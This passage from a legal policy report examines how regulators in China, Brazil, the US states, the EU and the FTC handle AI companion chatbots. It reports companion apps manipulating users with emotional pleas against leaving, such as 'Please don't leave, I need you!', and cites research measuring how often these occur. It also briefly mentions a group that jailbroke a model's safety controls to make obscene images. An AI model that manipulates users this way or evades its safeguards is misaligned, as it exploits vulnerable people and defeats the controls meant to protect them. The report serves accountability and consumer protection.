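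The prosecution responds that the defendants did much more than supply a tool. The trial court found that they had deliberately engineered the chatbot to generate pornographic material. They chose the model, decided how it would behave and charged for access. On this view, a user's request was only the last step in a process the developers had set up.

The prosecution has the stronger argument if its finding of deliberate engineering is right. Experts could help test that finding by running the sampled requests through both the original model and the version that Alien Chat's users received. If only Alien Chat's version wrote obscene replies, the developers' changes caused them. If both did, the case would look more like a failure to filter, which is a much weaker basis for saying that the developers produced the material. Wang Xiaohua, a law professor whom Cao quotes, argues that companion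 companies should control their prompt settings during development, which is where a court would look for intent.

A later case from Zhejiang province avoided the difficulty because the defendants had reportedly made the images themselves. According to OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026), a court there sentenced six people who had modified an AI model to get round its safety controls and used it to make obscene images and videos for sale.

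Enforcers elsewhere can apply the Alien Chat case's reasoning about design, but not the offence itself, because Chinese law bans pornography even for adults. Proof of an age check would therefore not have been a defence for the developers. China has also introduced rules specifically for AI companions (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026), which may make similar prosecutions less necessary.

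### Brazil's demand to Meta

In August 2025 Brazil's Attorney General's Office (AGU), which represents the federal government in legal matters, told Meta to remove chatbots that looked and talked like children and engaged in sexual conversation. Users had made them in Meta's AI Studio. According to PPC Land's *Brazil takes legal action against Meta over AI chatbots targeting children*, the presidency's communications office requested the action after reports by Reuters and the Brazilian outlet Núcleo, and officials had also tested the chatbots. BOOM's *Meta Faces Pressure in Brazil After AGU Flags AI Chatbots Mimicking Children* reported that the AGU also complained that Meta had no age filter to keep teenagers away from these chatbots.

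Meta had 72 hours to respond, but the demand was an extrajudicial notice, which is more like a lawyer's letter than an order. To force Meta to comply, the government would have had to go to court, and it does not appear to have done so. It could credibly threaten to, because Brazil's Supreme Court had voted in June to make platforms more responsible for what users post.

It is hard to tell how much effect Brazil's demand had, because 44 US attorneys general had also written to Meta about the same revelations before it announced changes at the end of August. Meta said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers and would temporarily limit teenagers' access to some characters. These changes concerned who could talk to the characters, whereas Brazil had asked Meta to remove the childlike ones.

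Brazil passed a stronger law a month later. It bars services with material unsuitable for minors from relying on users to declare their own age, so authorities would not have to start a future case with a letter.

### What each country can order, and how quickly

| | What the authority can order | Maximum penalty | Speed in its companion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Answers to questions, compliance by a set date, removal from search results | A$825,000 a day for not answering, A$49.5 million for defying a direction | Two product changes and one withdrawal within about five months of the notices |
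| Britain | Effective age checks; a court can block the service | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | No decision on Novi after nearly 11 months |
| China | Criminal punishment, through the courts | Prison | 17 months from detention to conviction |
| Brazil (2025 notice) | Nothing binding without a court | None under the notice | 72-hour deadline, no known ruling |

The fixed amounts matter for companion companies because most of them are small. If Character.AI earned as much every month as it did in its best month, ten per cent of its annual revenue would be about $6.4 million. Ofcom's alternative limit of £18 million is more than three times that.

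Australia's questions to companies seem to have achieved the most for the effort involved. The regulator didn't have to find wrongdoing before asking them, and the answers revealed facts that a family would otherwise have to sue to get, such as the number of safety staff. But the changes that followed were mostly voluntary, and a regulator needs a power like the direction to comply to make them last.

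### Better age checks and what they cost

Age gates like the one the Garante accepted for Replika in 2023 do not keep every child out. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 2% had used a companion app intended for adults. That is about 50,000 children nationally.

Squire Patton Boggs' *Phase 2 online safety codes* lists the stronger methods that the Australian codes recognise, none of which is clearly best for a companion chatbot.

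- **Identity documents** are the most accurate, though a child can borrow one. They also attach a legal name to an account that may contain someone's sexual fantasies or suicidal thoughts. Adults without documents lose access.
- **Payment cards** are easy to introduce, but they are poor evidence of age where teenagers can hold a card or use a parent's. Sewell Setzer was paying for Character.AI at 14, so Chai's decision to require a subscription should not count as an age check by itself.
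- **Facial or voice estimates** need no document. They can easily be out by two or three years, so an operator has to choose between admitting many 16-year-olds and asking many 20-year-olds for further proof.
- **Inference from behaviour** can catch a child who lied at the start and later mentions a maths test. A companion operator has unusually good material for this, but using it means analysing everybody's intimate conversations.
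- **Parental consent** suits younger children better than older teenagers, who may be talking to a chatbot about something they are afraid to tell their parents. An operator also has to check that the parent is real.

The codes also allow companies to combine methods. A reasonable combination would be to estimate every user's age from their face, ask for a document only from people near the age limit, and check again if the conversation suggests that the user is a child.

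Age checks put users' privacy at risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them in disputes about their age. A leak from a companion service could be much worse if it linked users' documents to their chats. The operator can lower this risk by having an outside company do the check, receiving only a yes or no, and making sure that the company then deletes the evidence.

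Australian operators must comply with privacy law when they check users' ages and consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the safety benefit, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots*. An authority that orders age checks without similar privacy requirements may create a new data protection case.

Checking age only when a user asks for restricted material affects fewer people than checking at login, and is usually the better choice for pornography. It would be dangerous for self-harm, because a person who has just written about wanting to die needs a crisis line, and a request for a passport might end the conversation. Operators should block encouragement of self-harm for users of all ages and check age only for material that is legal for adults.

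## Applying laws written for companion chatbots

Since 2025, US states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots. Some forbid operators from encouraging emotional dependence, which Australia's codes largely do not address. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, and ten other states had passed such laws by September 2026.

Under general law, a family or a state usually has to wait for an injury or a false claim and then prove it, but a companion law lets a state sue an operator simply for having no procedure for suicidal users. Technology lawyers told Bloomberg Government in February 2026 that existing law did not squarely cover chatbots. Legislators could also copy from the attorneys general's letters. The December 2025 letter asked for 16 safeguards, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026)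 marks those that a new bill would turn into legal duties.

States still use general laws against chatbot companies. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer protection statutes two weeks before New York's governor signed a second companion chatbot law, described in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

### Which chatbots the laws cover

New York's first law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), the system must do all of the following:

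- remember earlier conversations and preferences in order to personalise the interaction
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

An operator that stopped its chatbot from asking unprompted questions could therefore argue that the law no longer applied. Article 47 also excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could use that exclusion for ChatGPT.

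Whether California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law excludes bots used only for customer service or work, video game characters that cannot discuss unrelated or sensitive topics, and simple voice assistants. Assembly committee staff concluded that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that some cases may depend on subjective judgments, such as whether repeated customer service chats amount to a "sustained" relationship.

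Technology companies lobby over these definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Anyone whom the chatbot could reasonably mislead, and all known minors |
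| Break reminders | None | Known minors, every three hours |
| Suicidal users | Reasonable efforts to detect and address, with referral to a crisis service | No service without a published protocol that includes referral |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Reporting | None | Yearly from July 2027 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
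| Money | Up to $15,000 a day, paid into a suicide prevention fund | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees |

SB 243 gives California's attorney general no role, but public prosecutors could probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them act against any unlawful business practice.

### Notices and crisis protocols

All 12 state laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). These notices cost operators little and are easy for investigators to check, but they probably do little to reduce dependence. Research that the California committee quotes found that users often know a companion is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful.

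The three-hour interval is also too long. At Character.AI's average of 80 minutes a day, a typical user would never reach the first reminder.

Crisis protocols matter more, and an investigator in New York can test one by opening an account, writing that they want to hurt themselves, and recording whether the chatbot refers them to a crisis service. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), which reproduces the law, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator that had ignored the law since it took effect 13 months ago would now face a maximum of about $5.9 million.

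A referral is only a first step. By OpenAI's count, Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals before he died. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to go beyond a referral when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires operators to use clinical expertise in deciding what else to do.

### Sexual content and emotional dependence

SB 243 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing sexually explicit images to users they know are minors, or from "directly stating" that those users should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A written sexual role-play between a character and a 14-year-old might involve neither, and so fall outside this rule.

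New York's second law, Article 48, goes much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, and exempts work and customer service tools mainly where they can't discuss anything else. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), operators may not give minors a chatbot with any of 12 "unsafe" features. Besides sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, these include output that:

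- suggests the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user
- gives the chatbot's "personal opinions" or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user
- encourages secrecy or isolation.

The law also bars chatbots from using what a child said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from considering a child's suicidal message from the day before when it replies to a new one. California's second law avoids the problem by allowing a chatbot to remember information needed for the child's safety. New York's attorney general can make rules under Article 48 and should use them to add the same exception.

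Operators can lift the 12 restrictions for a user only after verifying that the user is an adult. They can accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and they must delete the evidence immediately. Markus Brinsa points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that every user therefore gets the child's version until they prove they are an adult.

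Penalties under Article 48 can reach $25,000 per violation, and the attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of data and algorithms. Terms of service can't waive liability. The law defines a "responsible party" to include individuals who control an operator's compliance, but the term appears nowhere else in it, so founders could argue that they are not personally liable.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or discouraging them from taking breaks. By default, operators must turn off memory and push notifications for children and limit them to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a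 parent can change those settings, and some extra rules on memory apply to users aged 16 and over.

### Reports and audits

From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they follow. The office will publish the data. A high number of referrals could mean good detection or many users in distress, and operators don't have to report their user numbers, so the figures will be hard to compare between companies.

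Adam's Law adds independent safety audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots, but it exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. Character.AI's revenue never came close to that threshold, so until then the audits will mostly apply to companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta, rather than to smaller operators that specialise in companions.

Another duty, which may be more useful to families, begins in July 2027. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and notify a parent where practicable. The parents of Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer had no such right when their children died.

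### What one family could claim under SB 243

SB 243 was the first US law to combine safety duties for companion chatbots with a private right to sue, according to the National Law Review. Suppose a 15-year-old in Sacramento signs up for a companion app in March 2026 and gives her real date of birth. She chats for five hours on each of 20 evenings without a break reminder. She writes four times that she wants to hurt herself, and the chatbot never mentions a crisis line. She then injures herself, and her treatment costs the family $9,000.

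| Claim | What she must prove | The operator's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis protocol | The operator let the chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol | It had a protocol, which failed on these four occasions |
| No break reminders | It knew she was a minor and sent none | Reminders would not have prevented the injury |
| No notice that she was talking to AI | It knew she was a minor and did not tell her | She saw the notice when she signed up |
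| Sexual content | An explicit image, or a direct statement that she should engage in sexual conduct | The role-play was only text and told her nothing of the kind |

She must also show that the app is a companion chatbot and that she suffered an "injury in fact" from a violation. The crisis claim is her best because that duty protects users of every age. If she had entered a false birth year, the other three claims would require showing that the operator knew her real age. It is unsettled whether telling the chatbot that she was in ninth grade would be enough.

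How much she could recover depends on what counts as a violation. If every missed reminder and every missed referral counts, there are 24 violations worth $24,000, and she would receive that sum because it exceeds her actual losses of $9,000. If each missing safeguard counts once, the minimum is $2,000 and she would receive her actual losses. Pain and distress could increase those losses considerably. The operator would also pay her legal fees, which makes a small case worth a lawyer's time.

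SB 243 may be more useful as support for an ordinary negligence claim. California law presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety statute meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of injury the violation caused. The family would still have to prove causation, but would have less need to argue about what a careful operator would have done. The operator's terms might still require arbitration of both claims, because SB 243 doesn't forbid it.

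### California's gap in early 2027

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's specific duties to known minors, including the three-hour reminders and the rule on sexual content. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California operators will apparently have neither set of duties to children, though the crisis protocol requirement will remain.

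The change could also affect old claims. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), California's Supreme Court held that repealing a purely statutory right without a saving clause can end pending cases. Operators will probably argue that Adam's Law ended claims over reminders and sexual content in this way. Families can reply that both laws preserve duties under other law, but a case based only on those claims would be risky.

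After July, a child can sue under Adam's Law only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. There is no $1,000 minimum. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

### The other state laws

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The table lists the ten states, besides New York and California, whose companion laws Tobey and colleagues analysed.

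| State | Takes effect | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | In force | No exception for business chatbots; evidence-based measurement of suicidal thoughts |
| Colorado | **January 2027** | Operators must make reasonable efforts to estimate age; chatbots may not pose as doctors, dietitians or lawyers |
| Connecticut | **January 2027** | Bans offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
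| Oregon | **January 2027** | Clinical standards for users who remain suicidal after a referral |
| Washington | **January 2027** | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user |
| Georgia | 2027 | Age estimates where the risk of sexual content justifies them |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Notices and crisis protocols, without extra duties to minors |

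Several of these laws also prohibit chatbots from claiming professional qualifications, as separate state laws on AI therapy do. Most of the chatbot laws apply their rules for minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. This test is broader than SB 243's and would help a child who lied about their age but later mentioned school.

Connecticut's law is probably the hardest to comply with. It resembles AB 1064, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of companions. A language model can produce almost any text, so an operator will struggle to show that a harmful conversation was not foreseeable.

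### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require operators to verify every user's age, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

Other senators have proposed letting teenagers keep using companion chatbots under restrictions. In June 2026, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which covers safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions between chatbots and children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

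In August a Senate committee advanced four children's online safety proposals, some of them covering chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicts a clash with a package the House has already passed, which several senators call "toothless". A separate Senate draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) and could displace much of what the states have done.

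### China and the European Union

China has the most direct national rules. Its Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued final measures on human-like interactive AI in April 2026, effective 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and sustain emotional interaction with users. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to an AI and issue a reminder after two hours of continuous chat. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. Larger services must carry out a security assessment.

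The EU imposes a much lighter duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this year but not this requirement. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

An operator such as Luka can argue that it is obvious to its users that they are talking to an AI. Even if it isn't, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a notice only by the first interaction, with no reminders. A user who sees that notice in January and hears the chatbot insist in June that it is human may have to rely on other law, including the Act's separate ban on manipulative AI.

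### Enforcement so far

Courts and regulators have almost never applied the laws written for companion chatbots. No attorney general appears to have sued under New York's Article 47, although the state's attorney general, Letitia James, promised in November 2025 to hold companies accountable for unsafe products, according to WSHU (2025). No California court appears to have decided a claim under SB 243, and no court appears to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to any of the state companion laws.

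Timing partly explains this, since SB 243 covers conduct from January 2026, while Adam Raine died in April 2025 and the Character.AI families' cases concern earlier events. New York's law requires little more than notices and a referral system, which an operator can add in weeks. A quiet first year could therefore mean that companies have complied, but nobody has published tests that would show whether they have.

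The closest states have come to enforcing companion chatbot laws is in the Character.AI bankruptcy, where 42 attorneys general have cited them in objecting to the sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) suggests that a buyer could inherit practices that would break these laws starting in 2027.

### Objections to the laws

The first objection is vagueness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's second law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 14-year-old shares a poem and the chatbot replies, "This is beautiful, and I think the last verse is the best," the reply could count as flattery and as a personal opinion, both of which New York bans. California bans only praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", which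 still calls for judgment but would clearly allow this reply. New York's attorney general could fix much of the problem by publishing examples.

Free speech challenges are the bigger legal risk. Courts usually accept laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, so the notices are fairly safe, but duties to assess and describe risks are less so. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California held that the state probably could not make online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Operators will compare that requirement with the risk assessments in Adam's Law. California can answer that its new law concerns injuries from using a product, not opinions about content.

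New York's bans on flattery and opinions are the most vulnerable to First Amendment challenges because they restrict what a chatbot may say. Users have free speech rights as listeners, so the California committee's staff were too confident in arguing that the government can stop an AI "operating on its own" without violating the First Amendment. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer at ZwillGen, expects challenges if states pass more restrictive laws, according to *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026). She says large companies often accept a common baseline because it stops competitors from saving money by skipping safeguards.

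The last objection is that teenagers will lose something useful. The California committee reports that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and 11% use them daily, and it quotes research on benefits such as comfort, constant availability and conversation without judgment. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. Parental controls help less when the problem is at home. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, may have good reason not to link an account to theirs.

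This objection is strong against the GUARD Act and Connecticut's law, which could push teenagers towards services that ignore the rules. It is weak against crisis protocols, because teenagers don't benefit from a chatbot that fails to mention a crisis line. Adults have a smaller complaint, which is that New Yorkers may have to prove their age to use an assistant that expresses opinions (Popular AI, 2026, *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*).

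## Proving that a chatbot's emotional design is unlawful

From January 2027, operators in New York may not let a chatbot make emotional appeals to minors. Most adults have only general law to protect them, and enforcers have mostly used it against problems such as the misuse of data, sexual content, missing age checks or false claims, rather than against emotional persuasion itself. It is harder to say what law a companion chatbot breaks if it only flatters users, tells them it loves them or makes them feel guilty for leaving.

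Suppose a 29-year-old woman in Brussels lives alone and pays €15 a month for a companion chatbot called Leo. Most nights, around midnight, she types that she is going to bed. Leo answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" She usually stays for another 40 minutes. After eight months she sleeps five hours a night, has received a warning at work and has stopped seeing her two closest friends. Leo has never claimed to be human, sent her anything sexual or given her medical advice.

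Leo is invented, but his plea comes from a companion app's reply to a goodbye, reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

### How often companions plead, and whether it works

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps. They held 200 short conversations on each, with a language model playing the user, then said goodbye and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand and judged 59% manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellbeing app.

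The researchers' overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Pleas like Leo's made up about a fifth of the manipulative replies, so they followed roughly one in 13 goodbyes on the other five apps.

To test the effect on people, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows four of the replies.

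| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Leo's plea | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper's headline result, an increase of up to 14 times in engagement, comes from the last of these replies. People stayed only 26 seconds longer after the plea than after a polite goodbye, which would add up to about two and a half hours over a year if it happened once a night.

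In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, 75% of the participants repeated that they were leaving. More than half of those who received the plea answered it politely. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages they sent after the other replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed.

The experiment has limits that an operator's lawyer would raise. The participants were paid adults who talked once to a companion they had never met, and the researchers didn't measure harm. A woman who has confided in Leo for eight months may respond much more strongly, or may have learned to ignore him. The researchers also don't know whether companies designed these replies or the models picked them up in training.

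### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which an authority must establish:

1. A company has put the AI system on the market or into use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
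3. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Leo's operator clearly meets the first condition. The second is easier to prove than the word "purposefully" suggests, because the ban also covers a model that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the company took sensible precautions. An operator could use that exception if its app pleaded once in 500 goodbyes, but not if it pleaded most nights.

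The Harvard experiment gives an authority half of the evidence it needs for the third condition. Participants were randomly assigned replies, so the replies caused the extra time. But someone who answers politely and repeats that she is leaving still knows what she wants. The woman in Brussels has a better argument, because the ban also protects people who recognise the influence but cannot resist it. When manipulation is personal to one user, as Leo's is, an authority can judge its effect on that user instead of on an average person.

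Harm is the hardest condition to prove. The European Commission gives two examples that involve almost the same product. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour is an example of significant psychological harm. A companion that uses human-like design to be more engaging, without being likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, falls outside the ban. Both could make the same emotional appeals, so the outcome depends on how the product affects its users.

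Lost sleep is usually reversible, which weakens the woman's case. The length of time, the warning at work and the loss of her friends help her, since cumulative effects matter. The operator could reply that something else caused these harms, such as a bereavement it knew nothing about. An authority would probably hesitate to act on her case alone, especially because the European Commission wants regulators to read the ban narrowly. Medical records, or a hundred users with the same pattern, would make the case much stronger.

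The case would also be stronger if the user were 15. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it does not require proof that the person could no longer make an informed decision. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotion and fosters unhealthy attachment in children. Loneliness alone does not count as a vulnerability under this rule because anyone can experience it, but exploiting an adult's loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

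The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act apply to every kind of AI system, so they cover companion chatbots regardless of how regulators classify them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) calls companions' place in the Act uncertain because regulators might class them as emotion recognition systems or as general-purpose models, and that uncertainty does affect the Act's other duties.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, which would include many companion operators, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €20 million could owe at most €1.4 million, much less than the €5 million the Garante fined Luka under the GDPR.

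The woman can complain to her national authority or through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. If she uses the tool, the AI Office may refer her complaint to a national authority with her consent. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, but they do not appear to have brought an Article 5 case over a companion chatbot. The first test of enforcement, in October, concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

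European consumer groups doubt that the ban will do much. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". Legislators have since added to the list of banned practices, but the additions Verdict reported, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material.

### EU consumer law sets a lower bar

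The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive suits Leo better. It bans misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken. An authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and the directive has no threshold of significant harm, as the European Commission acknowledges when it compares the two laws.

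Aggressive practices include undue influence, in which a trader uses a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed choice. Authorities consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune. Leo's operator holds eight months of the user's messages about her loneliness, and Leo pleads with her at midnight. These facts fit the definition reasonably well.

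The harder question is whether staying in a chat is a transactional decision. The term covers buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product. The European Commission's 2021 guidance also includes continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed, but it does not bind courts. The argument would be easy if Leo's app carried advertising. With a flat subscription, the authority would do better to argue that the pleas keep her paying.

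An authority would have the strongest case where a companion pressures a user not to cancel. The directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she does not buy. A companion that says it will cease to exist if she cancels does much the same thing, but the list refers to the trader's livelihood, not a character's, so an authority should also argue that the message is aggressive under the general test.

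The operator would mainly argue that an average consumer is reasonably well informed and would not take a program's distress seriously. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions, which weakens this argument. The Harvard experiment weakens it further because the participants were ordinary adults who knew they were talking to an AI, and the plea still delayed them.

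Consumers can also claim compensation or end the contract under the directive, whereas the AI Act gives the woman no right to damages.

### The FTC's unfairness test

If she lived in Chicago, Leo's pleas would have to meet all three parts of the test that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994 before the FTC could call them unfair. They would have to cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

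**Substantial injury.** Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, substantial injury usually means lost money or risks to health, and emotional effects are not ordinarily enough. Months of lost sleep could count as harm to health, but guilt about saying goodnight would not. The FTC may add up small injuries across many people, but that works better for unwanted charges than for half-minutes of lost time.

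The operator will argue that the user could reasonably have avoided the harm by closing the app. That is a good argument, because nothing prevented the user from doing so. The FTC has had more success when a company makes it hard to leave. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without clear consent and made cancelling difficult.

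In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 adults how they would react to each kind of goodbye. Intention to stop using the app averaged 70 on a 100-point scale after the plea and 46 after a neutral reply. People evidently notice a plea and dislike it, which supports the operator's argument that they can avoid it. The "one more thing" reply averaged 43, no worse than the neutral one, although it had kept people longest in the earlier experiment. It may therefore be a better target for an unfairness case than the plea, though it looks far more innocent.

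The FTC would have to weigh the benefits of a chatbot's plea for the user to stay, not the benefits of having a companion at all. Flourish said goodbye 200 times without manipulating anyone, so an operator would struggle to show that a chatbot has to beg users to stay in order to comfort them.

The woman's claim would probably fail on avoidability. She would have a better one if the pleas had led her to spend money.

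### The complaint about Replika

On 28 January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint with the FTC against Luka, alleging both unfair and deceptive practices. Anyone can request an FTC investigation this way, but the agency does not have to open one.

The deception allegations were conventional, and the FTC could check most of them against the advertisements. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that Luka advertised emotional and therapeutic benefits that nobody had clinically validated, misstated research, and ran testimonials from invented users that displayed real people's social media handles. It also alleges that Luka made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching, and directed some advertisements at teenagers.

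The groups also alleged that Luka designed Replika to be as human-like as possible, in ways that led users to form unhealthy attachments. The most specific allegations described in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) concerned money. Companions allegedly sent blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the premium version when users clicked on them, and suggested upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

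Those allegations come closest to passing the unfairness test because the FTC could count the purchases. It could compare how often users bought the premium version after such a prompt and after an ordinary one, and calculate refunds from the difference. Luka would argue that selling an upgrade to an interested customer is ordinary commerce. That argument is weak if its system detected users' distress and timed the offer to it.

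Nothing public appears to have come of the complaint, and the FTC left Luka out of its September 2025 questions to companion companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had written in a September 2024 statement about targeted advertising, quoted by Chow, that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". The complaint also came seven months before the Harvard paper, but a new one could cite the paper's finding that 31% of Replika's goodbyes were manipulative.

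### Has anyone decided such a case?

No court or regulator appears to have ruled that a chatbot's emotional design was unlawful manipulation. The Garante's decisions on Replika concern data protection and age verification. Kentucky's allegation that Character.AI used simulated friendship to extract children's data has not been tested in court, and families who alleged design defects have settled before any verdict.

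Belgium may have come closest in Europe to a ruling that a chatbot's emotional design is unlawful. Members of SAICC, a group that campaigns on companion chatbots, complained to the Belgian data protection authority and to the economy ministry's contact point for consumers. According to Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, one target was Chai Research, the company behind the "Eliza" chatbot. Neither body appears to have published a decision.

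A first case would be easier to win on some features than others.

| Feature | Most promising route | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | AI Act, where it reinforces a delusion or a plan for self-harm | Ordinary praise does no significant harm |
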